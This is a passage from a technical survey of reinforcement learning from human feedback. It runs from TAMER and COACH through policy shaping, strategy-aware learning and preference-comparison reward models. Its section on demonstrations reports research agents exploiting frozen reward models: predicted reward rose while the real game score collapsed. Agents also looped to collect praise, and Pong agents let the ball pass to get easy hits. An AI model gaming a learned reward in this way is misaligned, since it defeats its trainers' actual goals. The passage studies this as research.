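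Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared the four best methods on Mountain Car and on cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Here R is the programmed reward, Q is the agent's own action value, and β is the weight given to the approval model.

| Method | What the approval model changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The agent learns from R + βĤ | Helped on Mountain Car, no significant effect on cart pole |
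| Q augmentation | The agent uses Q + βĤ both to choose and to learn | Helped on both, but less than the two methods below |
| Action biasing | The agent uses Q + βĤ only to choose | Among the best on both |
| Control sharing | With probability β, the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ | Among the best on both |

For example, suppose Q is −100 for accelerating left and −101 for accelerating right, while the approval model predicts −1 for left and +0.5 for right. With action biasing and β = 1, the totals are −101 and −100.5, so the agent goes right. It then updates Q with the programmed reward alone. If the trainer was wrong about going right, the Q values will reflect that, and as β shrinks, they will eventually determine the agent's choice. Reward shaping instead adds the predicted approval to the reward used to update Q, so the trainer's mistake would distort the Q values.

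This ranking matters for corrections as well as ratings, because PPMP also uses the person's signals to influence what the agent tries. But it is based on models trained by two people for Mountain Car and by one of the researchers for cart pole, so it shows little about how well the methods work with different people.

The 2012 work also let a trainer step in while the agent was already learning from the programmed reward. The approval model's influence grew in situations where the trainer had recently given feedback and slowly faded elsewhere. The researchers considered the earlier methods, which lacked this adjustment, too brittle for a trainer who comes and goes.

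### Neural networks and late feedback

Deep TAMER, which Warnell and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the simple approval model with a neural network so that the method can handle states with very many variables. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) explains that the algorithm pairs each signal with the actions in a short window before it and trains the network to predict the signal for each of them. Deep TAMER also stores every pair and regularly retrains the network on a random sample of them. The network can thus learn from the same signal many times, which saves the trainer work, but old signals keep their influence even if the trainer's standards have risen since.

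Arakawa and colleagues combined Deep TAMER with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. Their method is action biasing with larger models. The agent trains the two networks separately and takes the action with the highest weighted sum of Q and Ĥ. The weight on Ĥ shrinks by 0.01% at every step.

They tested it mainly with a simulated teacher. In a maze of 8 by 8 cells, a program sent +1 if the agent had moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. It measured distance as if there were no walls, so it punished necessary detours, a systematic error that a human teacher might also make. The signal arrived at once in 30% of cases, one step late in 60% and two steps late in 10%. An algorithm that ignores delay therefore attaches 70% of the signals to the wrong action. Many of these errors are harmless because the wrong action deserves the same signal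 as the right one. They do harm when good and bad moves alternate, as they do early in training.

The researchers write that feedback can have "negative" effects on an algorithm that treats late signals as immediate, but their maze results show a loss of benefit more clearly than harm. Without delay, a DQN that simply added the feedback to its reward learned faster than one with no feedback. With delay, the two performed about equally. DQN-TAMER still benefited from delayed feedback, even though it wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely.

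They also stopped the feedback after 30 attempts, as a busy person might. Deep TAMER then stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the programmed reward. In a demonstration with a real person, a camera read the trainer's face while a small robot car explored a maze. A smile counted as +1, and expressions such as anger or sadness counted as −1. The car learned the route even though the software confused positive and negative expressions about 15% of the time. That figure doesn't measure the trainer's own judgement, which may have been much better or worse.

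### What trainers see changes how they teach

The Tetris trainers of 2009 saw only the game. In 2013, Li, Hung and colleagues tested whether trainers would be more engaged if the agent displayed information about itself, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. They put the game online, where people could train an agent as often as they liked for a week, and analysed data from 51 people in more than ten countries. One group saw the ordinary screen. A second group also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game. The third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, calculated from how far the current board was from the three most similar boards that had received feedback.

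| Screen | People | Training time | Feedback given | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | baseline | baseline | 926.5 |
| With past scores | 16 | +220% | +165% | 1,241.8 |
| With uncertainty | 19 | +128% | +390% | 645.1 |

Both charts made people train for longer and press the keys more often. The increases in feedback were statistically significant, though the tests were one-tailed. The people who saw the uncertainty chart gave nearly five times as much feedback as the control group, but their agents cleared the fewest lines. The differences in lines cleared could be due to chance, since each group had fewer than twenty people and their results varied widely.

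Li and colleagues think that people tried to improve whatever the chart measured. The uncertainty bar shrank after feedback on similar boards whether or not the feedback was correct, so a trainer could lower it just by pressing keys. When the researchers mapped the boards that had received feedback, those from the uncertainty group were spread much more widely. Many of that group's boards had a hump in the middle, and the agent probably had little to learn from them. Within the group, the trainers who concentrated their feedback had better agents.

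An earlier experiment, in Knox's doctoral thesis *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), tried to get more feedback from trainers by making the agent misbehave. According to Li and colleagues, the agent chose moves it rated as inferior whenever its trainer had recently given little feedback. Trainers then gave feedback more often, but their agents performed worse than those that always chose the move with the highest predicted approval.

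## Feedback as evidence about the right action, 2013 to 2019

TAMER and earlier methods turn a press of the "good" button into a number, which the agent tries to collect or predict. From 2013, several groups of researchers treated the press as evidence about which action the teacher considers right. Evidence can be strong or weak, so these algorithms can give more weight to a careful teacher's feedback than to a careless one's. They can also use silence as evidence, if they have a model of when a particular teacher tends to stay silent.

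### A teacher who is right with probability C

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) introduced an algorithm called Advise in *Policy Shaping*. It assumes that each "right" or "wrong" label from a teacher is correct with probability C, the *consistency* of the feedback.

Take an action that the teacher has labelled "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If the action is good, those labels had probability Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it is bad, they had probability (1 − C)ʳCʷ. An agent that begins with no opinion either way can compare the two, and after cancelling the common factors it gets

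P(good) = Cᴰ / (Cᴰ + (1 − C)ᴰ), with D = r − w

For C = 0.8 and D = 3, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. Only the difference matters, so three "right" labels have the same effect as ten "right" and seven "wrong". For C = 0.5, the result is 0.5 whatever D is, so the agent ignores the teacher, whose labels are no better than chance.

The agent also learns from the environment reward. Griffith and colleagues used a version of Q-learning that keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The agent draws a value for each action from these ranges many times, and estimates the probability that an action is best by counting how often its value is the highest. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the feedback and rescales the products to add up to 1.

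For example, an agent can go left or right, and the teacher's labels give right a probability of 0.985 and left 0.015. The agent's experience gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.1 × 0.985 = 0.098 for right and 0.9 × 0.015 = 0.014 for left, so the agent goes right 88% of the time. If further experience makes it 99.9% sure of left, it will go right only 6% of the time. The teacher therefore has the most influence while the agent knows little. PPMP later adapted this idea to binary corrections.

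Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher whose error rate they could set. They compared it with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, three of the methods that Knox and Stone had tried. In the table of Pac-Man results, a score of 0 means the agent earned as much over 300 games as one without a teacher, and 1 is the maximum.

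| Simulated teacher | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every move, always correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Labels 10% of moves, always correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Labels 50% of moves, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Labels every move, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |

(The published table attaches the settings of the second and fourth rows to each other's results; the order here follows the paper's text and graphs.)

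Advise had the best score in six of the eight tests across both games. Its advantage was clearest with the teacher who was right only 55% of the time. That teacher's feedback did almost no harm to Advise but made the other agents perform worse than they would have with no teacher. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers tuned the other three methods for a perfect teacher and kept those settings throughout. But they also found that the best setting for action biasing depends on the teacher's error rate, so anyone using it would have to retune it for each teacher.

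Advise needs an estimate of C, which nobody knows in advance for a real person. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the agent nearly ignore the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but it is risky because the agent then treats even a single wrong label as proof. Griffith and colleagues recommended a slight overestimate. They left learning C from the feedback itself to future work, and later methods did this.

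An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels still converts feedback into a value. D is a number, but the agent does not try to accumulate it. More "right" labels only make the agent more confident that an action is right, so it gains nothing by pacing back and forth to earn praise.

A more serious weakness is that Advise assumes mistakes are independent, which is false for a consistently biased teacher. If that teacher labels a good action "wrong" three times, Advise with C = 0.8 gives a probability of only 0.015 that the action is right. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extended the approach to neural networks in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, but they too tested it only in simulation.

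### Real teachers, and what their silence meant

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man stood still for a moment after each move, which largely removed the problem of late feedback. Everyone judged the same moves, and the researchers used each person's labels to train agents, with C set to 0.7.

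The researchers also had a simulated teacher judge the videos. It used one strategy that always won, and labelled a move "right" only if the move matched that strategy. The table shows the agents' average score over the 1,000 training games.

| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
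| People told that silence would count as "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected people to do worse than the program, but people did better. Pac-Man can be won in several ways, and the program marked winning moves as wrong unless they belonged to its own strategy, while people accepted other good moves. Most simulated teachers for binary corrections also compare the agent with a single trained policy, so they may have the same fault. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 30 agents trained on one person's labels had been trained by 30 different people.

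On average, the volunteers gave no label for 30% of the moves. Counting these silences as "good" improved the agents' scores, even when the volunteers had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean "bad". As Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge, this could have helped whatever the volunteers meant by their silence, because the experimenters had played the games in the videos themselves and had played better than chance. Labelling every move "good" also produced better agents than labelling every move "bad".

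### Inferring a trainer's strategy

Silence may also mean different things from different people. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, the dog can take silence as a sign that it acted correctly.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, looked for such differences among people who trained a virtual dog online. They classified each trainer by whether that person gave explicit feedback to more than half of the correct actions and, separately, to more than half of the incorrect ones. The numbers below count training sessions, and one person could take part in several, as Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) explain in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*.

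| Strategy | After a correct action | After a wrong action | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually reward | Usually punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually reward | Usually silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 |

Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer with three numbers. The error rate ε is the chance of misjudging an action. The other two are the chances of staying silent about an action that the trainer considers right (μ₊) or wrong (μ₋). The probability of silence is then

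after a right action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

For a reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, the probability of silence is 0.14 after a right action and 0.86 after a wrong one. Silence is about six times as likely after a wrong action, so it is fairly good evidence of a mistake. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is equally likely after either and gives no information about whether the action was right. Advise assumes this for every trainer.

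SABL must be given the trainer's strategy in advance, but an extended version, I-SABL, infers it. If a trainer has repeatedly rewarded the dog for running up when a rat comes from above, up is probably the right action there. I-SABL can then check how the trainer responded when the dog ran elsewhere in the same situation. If the trainer usually gave no feedback, silence probably means "wrong" for this trainer, and the algorithm can interpret silence the same way in situations where the trainer has not yet rewarded anything. I-SABL alternates between the two estimates, using its best guess about the right actions to weigh the possible strategies, then using the weighted strategies to improve that guess.

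Volunteers from a university and from dog-training forums tested the algorithms by teaching the dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Rats appeared in 12 places, and the dog could run in four directions. In the first study, the dog learned all 12 correct responses in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% for an algorithm similar to TAMER, which ignores silence, and 19% for one similar to Cobot's, which counts silence as a reward of zero. In the second study, which recruited only from dog-training forums, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. SABL's lower score the second time shows how much results can vary between groups of volunteers. Only 71 of the 126 volunteers in the first study finished training even one dog.

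In simulations, misinterpreting a trainer's silence could slow learning or prevent it. With a reward-focused simulated trainer on a 15-by-15 grid, I-SABL identified the task after an average of 69 steps. SABL needed 65 steps when it assumed the correct strategy and 153 when it assumed a balanced one. When it assumed a punishment-focused trainer, it failed in most runs because it treated each silence after a mistake as approval.

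A trainer's strategy can change, though. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) asked 30 online workers to teach a virtual dog household commands, such as taking a blue chair to the purple room. The dog often behaved correctly by itself, and in about four-fifths of sessions the trainers were mostly silent after both right and wrong actions. Explicit praise for most correct actions, the most common pattern in the cornfield task, was rare here. Twenty-six of the 30 people changed strategy at least once. They often went quiet after the dog had succeeded, apparently to check whether it could manage alone. SABL and I-SABL would misinterpret that change because they assume that μ₊ and μ₋ stay constant during a session.

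### Do people mean praise as a reward?

The algorithms above assume that teachers use praise to inform the learner, but teachers could instead intend it as an incentive, like a wage. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed an experiment to distinguish these two uses.

The researchers asked 39 people to help teach virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path around a garden. Each person saw 24 different dogs take one step each and responded to each step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to treats (+1). The steps covered every possible move, so the researchers could add up the feedback a dog would receive on a six-step loop that followed the path for a while and then cut back through the garden to the start.

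A teacher who uses treats as incentives should make sure that the total reward for walking in a loop isn't positive, or a dog that maximizes reward will repeat the loop forever and never reach the house. For 36 of the 39 participants, the total was positive, and it averaged 1.20 across all 39. The participants knew that dogs like rewards, since 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to nothing at all. Only one participant's feedback looked like a system of incentives.

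In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The loop still earned a net reward in 24 cases, although people gradually reduced their rewards as the dog improved. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) then let people teach real learning algorithms, some of which exploited such loops, and again found a strong bias towards communication. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* reports that people expect a punishment that conveys a message but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that leaves the offender worse off.

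These findings may explain the positive circuits that trapped Knox and Stone's agents. Trainers were commenting on individual steps, and the agents were adding the comments up. But not everyone in the first garden experiment commented the way Advise assumes. Seventeen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while another 17 mainly rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Advise would treat that praise as evidence that walking away was right.

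### Judging the learner against its own past

Ho and colleagues' first group judged dogs with no history. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether a dog's history matters. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the best route. The experimenters told people which kind of dog they had and showed them examples.

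Each participant watched three walks and responded to each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The program fixed the dog's behaviour in advance, so feedback had no effect on it. The third walk was always the "alright" one, and only the first two differed between groups. The researchers compared the groups' responses to the first step of the third walk.

| First two walks | Third walk | Average response | Median response |
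|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright (an improvement) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright (a decline) | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been doing worse before and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues call feedback that changes in this way *policy-dependent*. TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that the correct response to an action stays the same.

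The advantage changes in the same way, because it measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. In an invented example, the bad, alright and good routes have Q values of 0, 5 and 10. When the dog nearly always takes the bad route, V is about 0, so the alright route has an advantage of about +5. Once the dog nearly always takes the good route, V is about 10 and the alright route's advantage is about −5. When the dog has settled on the good route, that route's advantage is 10 − 10 = 0, so a trainer whose feedback follows the advantage would stop praising it. This would partly explain why Cobot's satisfied users were silent.

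Advantage matches people's feedback imperfectly. A dog that stayed alright has an advantage of about zero, yet people gave it −18.3 on average. They also punished it somewhat more than the dog that had got worse, although that difference could be due to chance. People seem to have compared the dog with its past behavior and with the route they wanted.

### Convergent COACH

In convergent COACH, the person takes the place of the critic in an actor-critic algorithm. If f is the feedback for action a in state s, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

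Δθ = α f ∇θ log π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and α is the learning rate. The term with ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves them unchanged. In a simple policy that keeps one score per action, with two equally likely actions and α = 0.05, one "good" (f = +1) raises the probability of the chosen action from 50% to about 51.2%.

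If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this procedure converges to a policy that no small change can improve, which is how the algorithm got its name. Trainers cannot see the agent's policy and must judge it from the agent's actions. In Ho and colleagues' eight-day experiment, trainers did this well, and their ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its actual ability. But nobody has shown that the size of people's feedback matches the size of the advantage.

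For robots that act many times a second, the algorithm assigns each signal to an action a fixed number of steps earlier and also gives some credit to the actions before it. It does this with an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions in which older ones fade:

e ← λe + ∇θ log π(s, a)

The update then uses e in place of the last term. The closer λ is to 1, the further back the credit goes.

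MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Ordinary signals of +1 and −1 used λ = 0.95, which halves the credit for earlier actions about every 0.45 seconds. A special reward of +4 used λ = 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to halve the credit, so it can reinforce a whole sequence of actions. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In one, the trainer taught it to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave the +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

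TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay near the ball with a rapid burst of rewards, and later gave a single reward for staying. The robot then drove off. For example, if TAMER's predicted approval was 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a reward of 1 would lower the prediction for staying, perhaps below the one for moving. In convergent COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the rewarded action more likely.

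In the robot tests, the trainer was one of COACH's inventors and deliberately used policy-dependent feedback, which favoured COACH. In a simulated comparison, each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. TAMER was slightly ahead of COACH when actions had fixed labels, but COACH was clearly better when the feedback equalled the advantage, and TAMER failed to improve in 29% of those runs.

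### Learning from pixels

The TurtleBot relied on hand-built detectors for the ball and the cylinder. Arumugam and colleagues wanted an agent to learn directly from the images in Minecraft, a 3D building game, with little feedback. They first trained part of the neural network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from the game, without human input. They then froze that part, so feedback only had to train the small remaining part.

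Like Deep TAMER, their Deep COACH stores feedback for reuse. Each time the trainer responds, the algorithm saves up to ten preceding steps with the signal. Another term in the update keeps the probabilities of different actions close together, so a few signals are enough to change what the agent does. The researchers added this term because trainers give up if they see no reaction.

The agent learned to walk to a gold block and, in a separate task, to patrol the edge of a room, with fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes of training. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed many signals before its behaviour began to change. On the patrol task it often stopped, and in some trials it lost the behaviour it had learned and never recovered it. The original COACH, which used a simpler model, did not learn either task reliably.

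The only trainers were two of the researchers, who ran the game at a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. They gave mostly negative feedback as the agent moved toward the block, whereas ordinary trainers in other studies had given mostly praise. The results show that the algorithm can learn from very few signals, but not that most people could teach it.

In Deep COACH, as in Deep TAMER, old feedback still affects learning after the trainer's standards have changed. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to choose each action, but it leaves the sign of the old feedback unchanged, so early praise for a detour still counts as praise once the agent has learned the direct route.

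### Is a changing judgement a mistake?

Policy-dependent feedback can look very unreliable even when it is correct. Suppose a trainer calls the detour "good" five times while the dog is improving and "bad" five times later. If the correct label for the detour never changes, half of these labels must be wrong. Advise would get D = 0 and a probability of 0.5, the same as with no feedback. But all ten labels may be correct if they are judged against the advantage, which changes as the dog improves. An algorithm that accounts for the dog's progress can use the first five to move it away from the green squares and the last five to move it on to the shortest route.

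Researchers who count every change of judgement as a mistake will therefore overestimate how often people are wrong. But the advantage cannot explain why people punished a dog that was doing as well as before, or why many praised any step that stayed on the path. People also get tired and press the wrong key, which can produce the same mixture of labels. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to record what the learner had been doing before each signal, and preferably what the teacher believed about it.

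## Choosing between two behaviours: preference comparisons, 2011 to 2022

Every rating depends on the trainer's standard, which the algorithm cannot observe and which may change during training. Showing the trainer two behaviours side by side removes part of this problem, because the trainer judges both by the same standard at that moment and only has to say which is better.

Scoring is also difficult in itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially when judging simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours. A person can hardly demonstrate how such a robot should move, or say whether a single joint movement was good, but can often see which of two attempts went better.

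Zhang and colleagues sort the early methods by what the program learns. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) used comparisons to learn a policy directly. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) used them to learn a model that predicts preferences, and Akrour and colleagues, who began working on comparisons in 2011, used them to learn a reward function. These methods handled only small problems. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's group relied on hand-coded features and asked people to compare whole attempts, in tasks with few states or only four degrees of freedom. Wilson's group simulated the teacher's answers with their own mathematical model, so their experiments did not test whether real people can teach this way.

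### Act, ask, fit

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to teach tasks that take an agent thousands of hours of experience. No trainer can watch all of that, as TAMER and convergent COACH would require. Their solution was to train a neural network, the *reward model*, to stand in for the person. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its rewards come from the reward model.
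2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and asks a person which is better. The person can also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discards the pairs that the person couldn't judge.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

The third process needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, then

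P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For totals of 3 and 2, the formula gives a probability of 0.731 that the behaviour with the higher total is preferred. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same result, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work the same way, with the chance that one player beats another depending on the gap between their ratings.

People also make slips, even on obvious pairs. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to

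0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708

The program then computes a penalty for each answer, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. The penalty is 0.35 if the person picks the clip with a total of 3, and 1.23 if they pick the other. Fitting means changing the network to minimise the sum of these penalties.

The allowance matters most when the totals are far apart. Suppose they differ by 10 and the person hits the wrong key. Without the allowance, the model gives that answer a probability of about 0.00005 and the penalty is 10, so a single slip can distort the reward model. With the allowance, the penalty is 3. For obvious pairs, the allowance amounts to assuming that the teacher is right 95% of the time, much like a fixed value of C in Advise. It is the same for every person, and it does not help when a rater is consistently wrong about one kind of situation.

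The program uses three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, to choose which pairs of clips to show a person. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the three models' predictions differ most. If the models put the probability that the person will prefer the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the answer will correct at least one of them. The answer is less informative if all three predict 0.7. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

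### What a few hours of answers achieved

The main tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Most raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of each task and played each Atari game for five minutes before rating it. They took three to five seconds per answer.

Each robot task used 700 human comparisons and each Atari game 5,500, which took people between 30 minutes and five hours. The raters saw less than 1% of what the agent did. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, not much more than the $25 of computing needed to train the agent. On all the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those that learned from the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, though the agents improved substantially on most games.

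The method also worked for behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of rating. The researchers did the rating in these demonstrations.

Experiments with simulated answers tested several variations of the method. When the program asked all its questions at the start of training, the reward model was accurate only for the kind of behaviour an untrained agent shows. In the tennis-like game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so rallies went on forever. Showing single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons. When the simulated rater gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of choosing between clips, the robot tasks went much worse, probably because total rewards vary so widely that they are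 hard to predict. Comparisons can therefore help the algorithm as well as the person, although in the Atari games neither kind of answer was consistently better.

### Demonstrations, and rewards that the agent exploits

A person can only compare what the agent does. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play rarely makes progress, all clips from an untrained agent look equally bad. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore let the agent begin by imitating recordings of an expert player and then improve through comparisons. They tested this on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work at 750 an hour. Most of their experiments used simulated answers based on the game score.

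With about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons it received. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They made performance worse in the racing game Enduro, where the expert had played rather poorly.

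Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model can replace the person. They froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. Although the models were already good when training began, this did not work significantly better than training with continued feedback in any game, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found behaviours that the model scored highly by mistake, so the predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed. When people keep giving feedback during training, they soon see such behaviour in the clips and can rank it lower. The researchers saw lasting exploitation only with frozen models.

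### Human and simulated raters

Both groups compared human answers with those of a simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers were usually somewhat less useful. In the robot tasks, they ranged from half as efficient as simulated answers to equally efficient. In Atari, Christiano and colleagues often needed about 40% fewer simulated answers than human ones to get the same result.

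| Task | Study | Human answers were | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Christiano and colleagues | Better | The instructions asked raters to prefer a robot that stands upright |
| Enduro | Christiano and colleagues | Better | Raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, not just overtaking |
| Q*bert | Christiano and colleagues | Worse | Short clips of this game are confusing |
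| Beamrider | Ibarz and colleagues | Better | Raters probably rewarded useful intermediate steps |
| Breakout and Pong | Ibarz and colleagues | Worse | Raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Ibarz and colleagues | Worse | Raters punished deaths, which do not affect the score, and the game is sensitive to mistakes |

Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The advantage on Ant came more from the experimenters' instructions than from the raters' own judgement.

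Ibarz and colleagues estimated that the raters made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. When they added random mistakes to the simulated answers, rates in this range made little difference in most games but considerably worsened results in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore cannot explain the poor results in Breakout and Pong, where the raters consistently wanted something other than a high score. Because they valued hitting the ball, the agent sometimes let the ball pass to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, punishing deaths made the agent passive. The raters also liked clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting reward trapped it in repetitive movements, much as praise had trapped Knox and Stone's robots in loops.

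### Fewer comparisons

Four years after Christiano's method, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of answers needed from people. One of its two main changes was to have the agent explore for 10,000 steps before asking any questions, with a built-in reward for reaching states unlike those it had already visited. The first clips then showed varied behaviour instead of random twitching, so the person had something to choose between.

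The other change lets the agent reuse its experience. Christiano's agents learned only from recent behaviour, because the rewards for older steps came from an outdated reward model. PEBBLE keeps the older steps and recalculates their rewards whenever the reward model changes. It also keeps the old comparisons, so it can learn a standard the rater no longer uses, as Deep TAMER and Deep COACH can.

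On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers performed as well as the same learning algorithm with the true reward. Even with 2,100 answers, the researchers' version of Christiano's method performed worse than its own learning algorithm did with the true reward. A program that never made a mistake gave all these answers. In separate demonstrations, the researchers taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used 900, but the two demonstrations differed in too many ways for the ratio to mean much. The researchers also used 200 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after it had earned the maximum programmed reward by walking on one.

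Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, tried PEBBLE with five volunteers, who had a budget of 400 comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm to open a window. PEBBLE struggled, but the arm learned faster and succeeded more often when the researchers supplied a rough reward, based on the distance between the gripper and the object, and used the comparisons only to learn a correction to it. The screen displayed each clip's total reward as a reference, so the volunteers did not judge entirely by eye.

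### What people compare

The Bradley-Terry formula, as these methods use it, assumes that people respond to the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards earned within the clip. Christiano's group encouraged this by telling raters to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. But people may still consider what would happen after the clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other, it scrapes the wall and escapes. The first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably choose the second.

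Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount that the actions in the clip cost compared with the best possible play. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V*(start) − (R + V*(end))

where R is the partial return and V* is the most that any policy could still earn from a state. Suppose each step costs 1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so V*(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal leave it three steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction leave it seven steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula predicts a 50% chance of either choice. If the formula uses regret instead, with less regret counting as better, it predicts that 98% of answers will favour the clip that approaches the goal.

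A clip's regret is the negative sum of its advantages, where each advantage compares an action with the best policy rather than the agent's current one. Unlike MacGlashan and colleagues' dog trainers, a person who judges by regret keeps the same standard throughout training, so old answers remain correct.

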